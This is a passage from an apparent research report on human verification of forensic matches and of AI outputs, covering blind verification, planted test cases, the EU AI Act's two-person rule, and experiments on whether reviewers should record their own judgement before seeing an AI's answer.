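Novices and experts reacted differently when they were given another examiner's supposed conclusions. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, gave 43 experts the same six comparisons. Sixteen of the experts also received a worksheet and an official report, supposedly by an internationally recognised examiner. Twelve received conclusions from someone described only as a competent examiner, and 15 received no conclusions.

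Knowing the earlier conclusions made the experts less willing to declare a match. The conclusions had a stronger effect on the novices, who were medical students. The experts made only four errors and the novices made 46, but these totals exaggerate the gap somewhat because there were twice as many novices.

So an experienced examiner doesn't necessarily accept a famous colleague's opinion without question. The experts knew they were taking part in a study, though, and may have suspected a trap. They might be less wary of someone they work with. Extra caution also leads to errors, since a second examiner who resists declaring matches will reject some correct ones. In both groups the first opinion affected the second, and an agency needs to prevent that if it wants to count them as two opinions.

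### Running a blind verification

The Houston Forensic Science Center, a public laboratory that mainly serves the city's police, has used blind verification for firearms evidence since 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure. Managers choose and assign the cases, and the laboratory masks the first examiner's notes and conclusions, which the second examiner can read in an ordinary verification.

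When both examiners have finished, a manager documents their separate conclusions before they compare results. If they disagree, they discuss their reasons and try to reach a common conclusion. If they can't, a third examiner analyses the evidence independently. By the end of 2018 the laboratory had completed 40 blind verifications. Eight led to a discussion, and none needed a third examiner.

All eight discussions ended in agreement, perhaps because one examiner had the better argument or because one was more senior. The expert group that reported to NIST worried that procedures for settling differences might make examiners less independent without improving their standards. Keeping both original conclusions on file at least lets a court see that the examiners initially disagreed.

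If an agency sends only declared matches for a second opinion, the second reviewer will know what the first one concluded. Ulery and colleagues therefore recommend verifying a mixture of conclusions. A police agency could send every match that might lead to an arrest, along with a random selection of searches in which the first reviewer accepted no candidate. The second reviewer should receive the probe image with either a lineup or the whole candidate list in a new random order, because a single face would reveal the first reviewer's choice.

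In the fingerprint study, treating a disagreement between two examiners as a failed match would usually have been a mistake. One examiner declared a match and the other excluded it in 7.7 per cent of paired examinations of matching prints and 0.23 per cent of those of non-matching prints. At these rates, the examiner who declared the match is more likely to be right unless fewer than about three in 100 pairs of prints match.

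Face reviewers make false matches far more often than fingerprint experts do, so their disagreements mean something different. The independent reviewers in the earlier example would disagree about 42 per cent of right candidates and the same share of wrong ones, so a disagreement doesn't change the chance that the candidate is right. If that chance was one in ten before the review, it is still one in ten, and the agency has no match to report.

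Some disagreement is just inconsistency, since examiners change about one in ten of their own decisions when they see the same prints again. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners after about seven months and found that most of the changes were to "inconclusive". A third opinion helps show which of the first two was unusual.

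### The two-person rule in European law

The EU's AI Act will soon require two people to confirm some biometric matches. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, which includes using facial recognition to identify people from a distance. An organisation may not act on such an identification unless at least two people with suitable competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it (European Commission, *Article 14*).

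The word "separately" suggests that each person must make their own check, but the article doesn't require the second person to be unaware of the first one's answer. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, suggests a fairly relaxed reading, in which both people may belong to the same organisation, one of them may operate the system, and it may be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications. An operator who has seen the similarity score and a colleague who has seen the operator's answer could probably satisfy the rule.

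The requirement also doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

Nobody has to follow the rule yet. The Act generally applied from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation adopted that May postponed the rules for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives as one reason that technical standards arrived late.

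Regulators will then have to decide how to test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that two people signed, but someone has to give them a false match to find out whether they would refuse to sign it.

### Averaging a person's rating with the machine's score

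The software's score can also serve as the second opinion. Reviewers who see the score may be swayed by it, but hiding it wastes information. An agency can avoid both problems by collecting the reviewer's rating first and then calculating a combined score.

Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, tested this on existing answers from 73 people, of whom 27 were forensic face examiners and 32 were students. Each person had judged 84 pairs of faces on a scale from 1 (sure they are the same person) to 5 (sure they are different people). A neural network had measured the difference between the faces in each pair. The researchers stretched its measurements, s, to fit the range of the human ratings, h:

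scaled score = (s − s_min) ÷ (s_max − s_min) × (h_max − h_min) + h_min

They then averaged the scaled score with the person's rating. For example, if the network's measurements run from 0.2 to 1.2, a pair that measures 0.4 is a fifth of the way along the range, so its scaled score is 1.8 on the human scale. If the reviewer gave the pair a 4, the average is 2.9, which is close to the middle, as it should be when the two disagree.

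Averaging helps when the person and the software make different mistakes, because a good judgement from one can offset a bad one from the other. But the less accurate one mostly adds noise if the gap is large. Under what Phillips and colleagues call the proximal accuracy rule, two judges should be combined only if their accuracy is similar. The software's area under the ROC curve was 0.947. Adding a person's judgement could improve on the software alone if that person scored no more than 0.092 lower, which means at least 0.855.

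| How the final answer was reached | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| Every person averaged with the software | 0.962 | 0.874 |
| People within 0.092 averaged with the software, which otherwise decided alone | 0.969 | 0.947 |

When the researchers averaged every reviewer's judgments with the software's, about a quarter of the combinations did worse than the software alone. The selective rule prevented this by excluding the weakest reviewers.

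Phillips and colleagues chose the limit of 0.092 because it gave the best results on this test, so it may not suit other tests. On a second test, the software's advantage could be even larger. The network was also old, from 2015. If modern software makes almost no errors on a set of good photographs, few people will be accurate enough to improve on it. The test also didn't use pairs of lookalikes from a huge database. Those pairs would all have high scores, so the scores would do less to separate right candidates from wrong ones.

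Two people's ratings can be averaged in the same way, and the rule about similar accuracy can be applied to them too. Phillips and colleagues cite earlier research in which averaging independent ratings improved accuracy about as much as discussion did. Averaging would therefore be a reasonable alternative to Houston's consultations, and the reviewers' seniority could not influence the result.

The averaged figure already includes the software's evidence, so the agency should keep the reviewer's own rating on file as the independent check. The agency also needs to know how accurate each reviewer is before deciding whose ratings to use, which it can learn only from cases with known answers.

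### Planting cases in ordinary work

Accredited forensic laboratories already have to test their staff, but the staff usually know they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* points out that the tests laboratories buy differ from routine cases in packaging and paperwork, and that people may take more care with them. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 American study in which laboratories made more errors of both kinds on disguised samples than on declared ones. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, a 2026 critique, compares such tests to calibrating an instrument. Failing undermines any claim to accurate results in the field, though passing doesn't guarantee them.

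Houston's laboratory therefore plants disguised tests among its real cases. Staff from a separate quality division invent a suspect, take a case number from the police records system and choose a real address in the city. Several police officers let the division submit requests in their names. The division tells them after it submits a request, so that they don't give the test away if an analyst calls with a question. For fingerprint cases, staff leave their own prints on lift cards, and the local database holds those prints under false names.

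Between September 2015 and the end of 2018, analysts completed 901 cases in the programme, all satisfactorily. These included the 40 blind verifications, which the examiners knew about. Analysts recognised 51 of the other 861, or about 6 per cent, as tests. They noticed handwriting too neat for a police officer's, fingerprints on a crowbar where nobody would hold it, and a gun from the laboratory's own collection. One examiner guessed correctly because a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never handled it.

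The laboratory gives analysts a Starbucks gift card for spotting a test and charges them a dollar for a wrong guess. They have to explain how they recognised the test, which helps the quality division disguise the next one. The scheme also made analysts unusually alert to possible tests. That could be a benefit if it led them to treat every case more carefully, but the results would then be a poor guide to laboratories without such a programme. An agency should leave recognised tests out of its error rate.

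In 2018 the fingerprint section spent about $20 on materials for planted cases and $6,060 on tests from outside suppliers. Toxicology spent more, nearly $29,000, because the laboratory had to buy blood samples. Labour costs more than supplies, and Hundl and colleagues suggest that a programme like theirs needs at least two full-time staff.

Facial recognition searches should be easier to fake than crowbars, because the reviewer sees only images on a screen. Ulery and colleagues also thought hidden tests were more practical where casework is fully electronic. Airports already automate hidden tests for baggage screeners. Software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then displays a message that the weapon was artificial.

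To test for false matches, a police agency could confirm that a volunteer is not in the database, film them with a shop-style camera, and submit a still as a probe image. Every face on the candidate list would then be wrong but would belong to a real person, so the case manager would have to intercept any match before a detective could act on it. In most of Houston's fingerprint test cases, by contrast, the right person was in the database.

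### Why rare errors are easy to miss

Planted cases might also make reviewers better at their jobs, because people are more likely to miss something they seldom encounter. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In Papesh and Goldinger's experiment, for example, people missed more of the mismatched faces when these were rare. Mueller and colleagues cite another study that found the effect in professionals.

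Training doesn't seem to prevent people from declaring more false matches when matches are common. Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022), in *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, asked 111 forensic science trainees and 114 novices to judge 100 pairs of fingerprints. Half of the pairs matched for some participants, and 90 per cent matched for others. Both groups declared more false matches in the 90 per cent condition. Instructing participants to compare specific features made no difference. The trainees were not yet experts, so experienced examiners might do better.

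The effect can also work in the other direction. If most searches return only the wrong people, the reviewer may overlook the right person.

In an interview with Gordon (2023), *What does the low prevalence effect mean for forensic science?*, Growns proposes adding known non-matches to examiners' casework but doubts that busy laboratories could handle enough of them. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 candidates, of which 950 are right. Planting 50 more wrong ones, about Houston's target of 5 per cent of casework, raises the share of wrong candidates from 5 to 9.5 per cent. That share is still as low as in the experiment where people missed nearly half of the wrong candidates. To reach an even split, the agency would have to plant 900, almost doubling the work.

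Planting a few cases therefore measures errors but does little to reduce them. Growns mentions two easier remedies from research on visual search, concentrating the rare items in occasional bursts and telling people that someone is monitoring them. At the time of the interview, nobody had tried either one on fingerprint or face comparison.

The effect also complicates formal testing. A reviewer who catches 75 per cent of wrong candidates in a test where half are wrong may catch far fewer at work, where wrong candidates are rare. Test cases planted in ordinary work avoid this problem, as long as they are rare enough that the proportion of wrong candidates barely changes.

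### How many planted cases are enough

A perfect record means little if the tests were few. If a reviewer errs on a proportion p of such cases, the chance of completing n of them without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent. For all but very small n, it is close to

p = 3 ÷ n

Someone who makes no errors in 300 planted cases therefore has an error rate below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. One error in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent. The table includes the 107 fingerprint comparisons that Houston's analysts completed and uses their section's target of ten planted cases a month.

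| Planted cases without an error | Error rate is probably below | Time needed at ten a month |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 3 months |
| 107 | 2.8% | 11 months |
| 300 | 1% | 2½ years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 25 years |

No single laboratory could easily confirm a false match rate as low as the 0.1 per cent in the 2011 study. The firearms section plants one case a month, so it would need 25 years to support a rate of even 1 per cent. These figures also assume that every planted case tests for the same kind of error. An agency that wants to support a 1 per cent rate for both false matches and misses needs 300 planted wrong candidates and 300 planted right ones.

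Pooling results from many reviewers makes it easier to reach the number of test cases needed, but it can hide a weak reviewer. Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, tested 173 volunteers and found that a limited number of them made most of the errors. If 30 reviewers split 300 planted cases evenly, each gets ten. A reviewer who accepts a fifth of all wrong candidates has about an 11 per cent chance of making no errors on those ten.

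Inconclusive answers can also make a record look better than it is. *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* (Kukucka, 2022) criticises a handwriting study that reported false matches in 114 of 3,713 decisions, or 3.1 per cent. That total included inconclusive answers; without them, the rate was 3.6 per cent. The fingerprint study's 0.1 per cent rate also includes inconclusive answers in its denominator. A reviewer who called every planted image too poor to judge would get a perfect score by this method, so an agency should report how often reviewers gave a definite answer as well as how often they were wrong.

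### When a reviewer fails

An unexpected answer may be the tester's fault. In Houston, one analyst correctly found methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine. The quality division had contaminated the sample while preparing it. In a face test, a volunteer who is supposed to be absent from the database might have an old booking photograph in it.

If the answer key is correct, the agency can give the same case to several other reviewers without telling them why. If most of them make the same mistake, retraining one person will achieve little, and the agency may need sharper probe images or a stricter rule about which ones it accepts. Houston's laboratory, for example, added a third check on the forms after a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box for fingerprint work.

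Removing reviewers after one error would be a mistake. A reviewer who errs on 5 per cent of planted cases has a 64 per cent chance of at least one error in 20 of them, so the agency would eventually lose most of its staff. Those who remained would learn to answer "inconclusive" whenever they had any doubt. But a reviewer who repeatedly fails on cases that colleagues get right should stop making comparisons that could lead to an arrest until further tests show improvement.

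The reviewer should also find out what went wrong. The expert group that reported to NIST noted that experience doesn't make people more expert unless they get quick and accurate feedback, which examiners rarely get in real cases. Just telling people they were wrong may not be enough, since it didn't curb overconfidence in the students who chose filler fingerprints. Going through the images with the reviewer to find the overlooked difference seems more promising.

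A mistake on a planted case harms nobody, but the same reviewer may have made similar mistakes in real cases. After a serious failure, the agency should have someone else re-examine that reviewer's recent matches blind, starting with any that led to someone being jailed.

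## Judging before or after seeing the AI's answer: evidence from medicine and other work

A doctor, lawyer or official who checks an AI system's answers could apply the forensic rule behind linear sequential unmasking and write down their own answer before seeing the system's. Medicine is well suited to testing this because researchers can take old cases with known diagnoses and mix wrong AI answers with right ones. In most of these experiments, people who judged first were less likely to follow bad advice, but also less likely to follow good advice.

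### Four workflows and three measures

| Workflow | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|
| Answer shown at once | Sees the case and the AI's answer together |
| Own judgement first | Records an answer, sees the AI's, then keeps or changes their own |
| Answer on request | Works on the case and consults the AI only if they want to |
| Independent judgements combined | Never sees the AI's answer; a fixed rule combines the two |

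Researchers judge these workflows by how often people agree with the AI, how often their final answers are right, or how many of the AI's errors they catch. A reviewer can do better on one measure and worse on another. Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A reviewer who accepts every answer agrees with the AI 100 per cent of the time and is 90 per cent accurate, but catches none of its errors. A second reviewer, who rejects six of the wrong answers and ten of the right ones, agrees 84 per cent of the time and is 86 per cent accurate, but catches six errors.

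*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, uses "over-reliance" for accepting incorrect advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice.

High agreement is also hard to interpret outside the laboratory. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) describe RisCanvi, a system that rates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Officials see its rating before they confirm or modify it. They disagree with it only 3.2 per cent of the time, although just 18 per cent of the prisoners it rates as high-risk reoffend. This suggests rubber-stamping, but the officials could be right to agree with most of the low-risk ratings.

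### Wrong answers shown at once

The largest effect of wrong advice appeared in a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, each shown with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The researchers measured how often the radiologists gave the correct rating despite a wrong suggestion.

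| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are far bigger than the few percentage points by which a misleading label changed people's decisions about pairs of faces, possibly because the mammogram scale has several neighbouring categories and a radiologist can move to the suggested one without feeling they are making a serious mistake. The experiment measured how much harm an early suggestion can do, but no group rated the mammograms before seeing the suggestion, so we can't tell how much of that harm a delay would prevent.

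The initial run of correct suggestions may also have mattered. *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment*, a trial registered for the summer of 2026, was designed to test whether helpful advice in two cases makes people more likely to follow misleading advice in another.

Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 23 per cent of readings, compared with 63 per cent without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63 per cent of readings with or without AI. With only nine readers, one or two unusual people could account for much of the difference between groups.

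Seeing an AI's answer can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. In an experiment reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer 35 per cent of the time without AI advice and 1 per cent of the time with it. Offering money for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7 per cent. A reviewer who sees a candidate immediately may therefore seldom choose an option such as "the image is too poor to say", even if the form includes it.

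### Writing down an answer first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each. Eleven saw the AI's answers along with the image. The other eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis, which they could then revise.

| Measure | AI shown at once | Own diagnosis first |
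|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The last two rows cover only findings on which radiologists usually agree, because the answer key came from a vote among radiologists and is most reliable there. The forensic rule would predict this pattern of fewer accepted errors and fewer accepted correct answers. But the differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure here because only 7 per cent of the findings were present. Marking every finding absent would have scored 93 per cent, more than either group did.

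The radiologists who diagnosed first rarely changed their minds, although the AI was more accurate than they were. They revised 70 of 10,560 decisions, about 5 per cent of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

Lay people have shown clearer benefits from judging first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", interfaces that make people think before they accept an answer, including one that required a first judgement. Participants had to find and replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. The forcing interfaces reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's recommendations did, but didn't eliminate it. People tended to perform better with the interfaces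 they liked less. Those who enjoy demanding thought benefited most, so requiring a first judgement may give less help to the reviewers who need it most.

Agudo and colleagues had 150 people in Spain judge whether defendants were guilty on the basis of witness statements. Some of the supposed AI's assessments were wrong, and these reduced accuracy more when people saw them before judging. According to *Judge first, then ask*, a training module that summarises the experiment, people who judged first were nearly twice as likely as the others to be right when the AI was wrong, but did worse when it was right.

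A fall in over-reliance may mean only that people are following the AI less, not that they have become better at spotting errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment that varied how an AI with 75 per cent accuracy presented its advice, including the level of detail and explanations. The changes affected how often people followed the advice but not how well they told right advice from wrong. Labels on pairs of faces had a similar effect.

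### Doctors and language models

Doctors usually consult a language model when they choose to. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested this arrangement in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomised trial in which 50 doctors worked through up to six written cases. Access to a model made almost no difference to their diagnostic reasoning. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with access had a median score of 76 per cent, and those without it scored 74. The model alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it.

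Several of the same researchers then designed a more structured procedure around GPT-4, an OpenAI model. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) assigned 70 American doctors to see the model's analysis either before or after giving their own. In both groups, the model also produced a comparison of the two opinions, with criticisms of each.

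| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's answer first did 8.9 points better, which was statistically significant. These results are evidence against the forensic rule, but the trial measured the overall quality of answers with a model that was mostly right, and didn't test whether either group would catch a planted error.

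It also failed to keep the model's answer independent. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The instructions were for the model to analyse the case before considering those answers, but it apparently didn't. The model's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 per cent of a sample of these cases, compared with 3 per cent when the model went first. A doctor who saw such a list might have been reassured by a repetition of their own diagnoses. An organisation can avoid this by getting the model's answer from the case alone and hiding it until the doctor has finished.

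*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports on a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician, a medical digest, adds that about 70 per cent of the doctors in each group chose to consult the AI.

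Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and their leading diagnosis was correct 90.5 per cent of the time. Doctors given flawed advice scored 73.3 and 76.1 per cent on the same measures. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points for reasoning and 18.3 points for the leading diagnosis. These are averages over all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If it did no harm in the other three, it must have lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points in the cases with errors.

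So neither training nor the freedom to ignore the AI was enough to protect these doctors. The trial can't show whether training helped, because everyone had it, or whether a compulsory first diagnosis would have helped. It also had no group without AI, but the American doctors who worked without AI scored 74 or 75 per cent on similar tests. This suggests that doctors may do about as well with no advice as with advice that contains errors in half the cases, though the doctors and cases differed.

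*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that less experienced doctors gained the most from a model's suggestions when diagnosing rare blood diseases. Specialists didn't improve. Biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

### When the answer comes with a source

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors in dermatology from 21 countries first answered questions unaided. They then saw a language model's answer with citations, rated whether each cited source supported it, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

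These doctors were much more willing to change their minds than the veterinary radiologists. When they were wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer 64 per cent of the time. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer 65 per cent of the time, but this depended heavily on the citations. Doctors who thought no source supported the model's wrong answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a source did support it kept their own in only 8 of 23.

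The citations may not have caused all of this difference. The researchers didn't assign convincing and unconvincing sources at random, and a doctor who had already begun to believe the model might have been more easily convinced by its sources. Even so, the result shows a weakness in judging first. Recording a doctor's answer beforehand can show that the doctor initially disagreed with the model, but it doesn't stop a persuasive-looking source from changing the doctor's mind.

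The published counts also imply that the model was right in 87.5 per cent of these decisions, so the doctors would have been more accurate if they had always copied it.

### Combining answers that nobody has influenced

A reviewer who never sees the AI's answer can't be swayed by it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree in *Beyond AI advice*. A person and an AI system judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person's independent judgement decides the answer.

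The researchers simulated this using ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on subjects such as skin cancer, colonoscopy, fake videos and predictions of rearrest. On every dataset, the tree was more accurate than people who had received the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It was also more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons with people whose AI advice came with explanations. It was less accurate in three, all on a test of spotting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51 per cent of the time and made poor tie-breakers.

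People used the AI's advice badly when it contradicted their own judgement, adopting it in 34 per cent of cases where it was right and 20 per cent of cases where it was wrong. If accepting right advice counts as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.4. The same calculation gives about 0.7 for the dermatology doctors in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues. Volunteers who compared difficult pairs of faces without labels scored 1.39. People may find it easier to judge a case than to judge whether somebody else's answer is right.

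When the AI was right in a dispute, a tie-breaker who hadn't seen its answer agreed with it 71 per cent of the time, about twice as often as people who had received the answer as advice. When the AI was wrong, the tie-breaker rejected its answer in only 47 per cent of disputes, whereas people with advice kept their own correct answer in 80 per cent. The tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time.

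This happens because the voting rule requires both people to contradict the AI to overrule a wrong answer, whereas a reviewer working alone can overrule it without a second person's agreement. The tree is therefore poor at catching the machine's errors, even though it is a good way to get accurate decisions. An organisation that wants a check could collect the same independent judgements but look for more evidence after every disagreement instead of settling it by a vote.

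### Do people and AI beat the better of the two?

Hundreds of experiments have compared how people perform with and without AI, and fewer have also tested the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 of them. It used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between averages in standard deviations, so that studies of speed and accuracy can be compared. On average, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone, with a g of −0.23. They did better than either alone where people were more capable than the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI was more capable.

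The same researchers later had AI agents find and read studies of generative AI, which produced 1,955 results from 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). People working with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.53, conventionally a medium-sized effect. In the 171 results that included the AI alone, the combinations again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, with a g of −0.35.

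Better AI has therefore not removed the problem, because people have more opportunities to wrongly overrule a more capable system. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, but that is a correlation across very different experiments. The researchers also checked only small samples of the agents' work. We can't determine from an average over so many tasks when a particular reviewer should see the AI's answer, since most experiments measured performance rather than how many of the AI's errors people caught.

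### The case for showing the answer

The evidence is mixed on whether withholding the AI's answer at first slows doctors down. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image in both groups. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the AI's answer first. The gap grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded doctors who hadn't followed the instructions.

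An extra minute or so is acceptable for a diagnosis or an arrest, but not for a routine task that someone repeats hundreds of times a day. Independent combination takes more work because some cases need a tie-breaker, between 22 and 49 per cent of them in Berger and colleagues' tree. It saves work only in comparison with larger panels. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) found that the method needed 28 to 44 per cent fewer human decisions than a majority vote among people and was up to 10 percentage points more accurate.

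A more serious objection is that people become attached to their own first answer. The veterinary radiologists' 5 per cent revision rate supports this, as does a study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's group at Harvard, which *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises. The AI outperformed most of the radiologists, but its help didn't improve their average accuracy because they gave its answers too little weight. People can still change their answers often after committing to them, as the dermatology doctors did. When people won't, an organisation can keep the first judgement and let someone else make the final decision.

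Early access to AI may also help people learn. In April 2026, four professors at the University of Minnesota published a randomised trial with about 100 law students. According to Midwest Frontier AI, one group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start and the other used it only as a final editor. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Daniel Schwarcz, one of the four, discusses the finding that students who used AI early did better later, even without it. This weakens the argument that people must always work alone first to keep their skills, but it is less relevant to an experienced reviewer whose job is to find the AI's mistakes.

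The hardest objection to answer is that a person's independent judgement may add only noise when the AI is far more accurate. The tree's expected accuracy, if everyone's errors are independent, is

h × a + h² × (1 − a) + (1 − h) × a × h

where h is the accuracy of each person and a is the AI's. The terms cover cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where two people correctly overrule the AI, and where the AI and the tie-breaker correctly overrule the first person.

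| AI alone | Tree with people who are right 70% of the time | Tree with people who are right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 86% |
| 80% | 83% | 90% |
| 90% | 87% | 93% |
| 97% | 90% | 95% |

The tree beats the AI alone only if the AI's odds of being right are lower than the square of a person's odds. For people who are right 80 per cent of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 and the square is 16 to 1, so the AI must be less than about 94 per cent accurate. The real limit is probably lower, because people and AI tend to make some of the same mistakes. Researchers who averaged face ratings found a similar limit, that two judges should be combined only if they are about equally accurate.

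Some medical systems may already be past this limit. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which eight pathologists reviewed the same cases with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3 per cent). Pathologists went from a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 477 readings and from right to wrong in 32. These counts imply that they were right 83 per cent of the time alone and 91 per cent with help. If they had copied the AI, they would have been right almost 98 per cent of the time. If errors were independent, the tree would have been right about 96 per cent of the time, more often than the pathologists with help but less often than the AI alone.

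A hospital that wants the most accurate diagnosis for each patient has little reason to hide such a system's answer from its doctors. But the hospital can learn how accurate the system is only by comparing its answers with reliable diagnoses, and accuracy in one trial may not carry over to another hospital's slides or patients. Having doctors judge a random sample of cases before seeing the system's answers would help reveal a decline in accuracy without slowing down the other cases. Requiring a first judgement in every case is easier to justify where errors are common, or where accepting a single error can put someone in jail.

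Organisations can also withhold only some of the AI's answers. Rajpurkar proposes that AI handle the cases it is confident about and clinicians take the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure themselves. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a related idea by hiding the predictions the AI was least certain about. This reduced the overall harm from wrong advice, but clinicians produced more false negatives, perhaps because some took a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

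## Designing the review of a model's written claims

People usually check a language model's written answer with that answer in front of them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens this to "consultancy", where one model argues for one answer and a person decides whether to accept it. Consultancy is harder than other one-to-one review because the model supplies reasons as well as an answer. An organisation that wants a more independent check could use a lineup of answers.

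### From faces to claims

| Police lineup | Review of a model's claim |
|---|---|
| Suspect | The model's claim |
| Probe image | The evidence, such as a document, a table of figures or a test result |
| Fillers | Alternatives known to be false |
| Officer who runs the lineup | The interface that displays the options |
| Choosing nobody | "None of these" |

Suppose a model reads a company's accounts and reports that revenue was £41 million. The reviewer would get the accounts and four figures, without knowing which one came from the model. The fillers could be the previous year's revenue, this year's profit and the revenue of one division.

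An interface can reveal which answer is the model's by listing it first or showing it with more decimal places than the others, just as a lineup administrator can reveal the suspect by glancing at their photograph.

### Which claims suit a lineup

A lineup works best for a closed question that a source can settle, because the organiser can then find alternatives that are plausible but definitely wrong.

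| Question for the reviewer | Fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What revenue do the accounts report? | Good | The accounts contain one right figure and many tempting wrong ones |
| Does this passage support this sentence? | Good | The reviewer can read both, and similar passages are easy to find |
| Is this 40-page report sound? | Poor | It makes hundreds of claims and may leave out important evidence |
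| Is this a good design for a bridge? | Poor | Several designs may be good, so the alternatives aren't clearly wrong |
| Will this company go bankrupt next year? | Poor | Nobody knows yet which answers are false |

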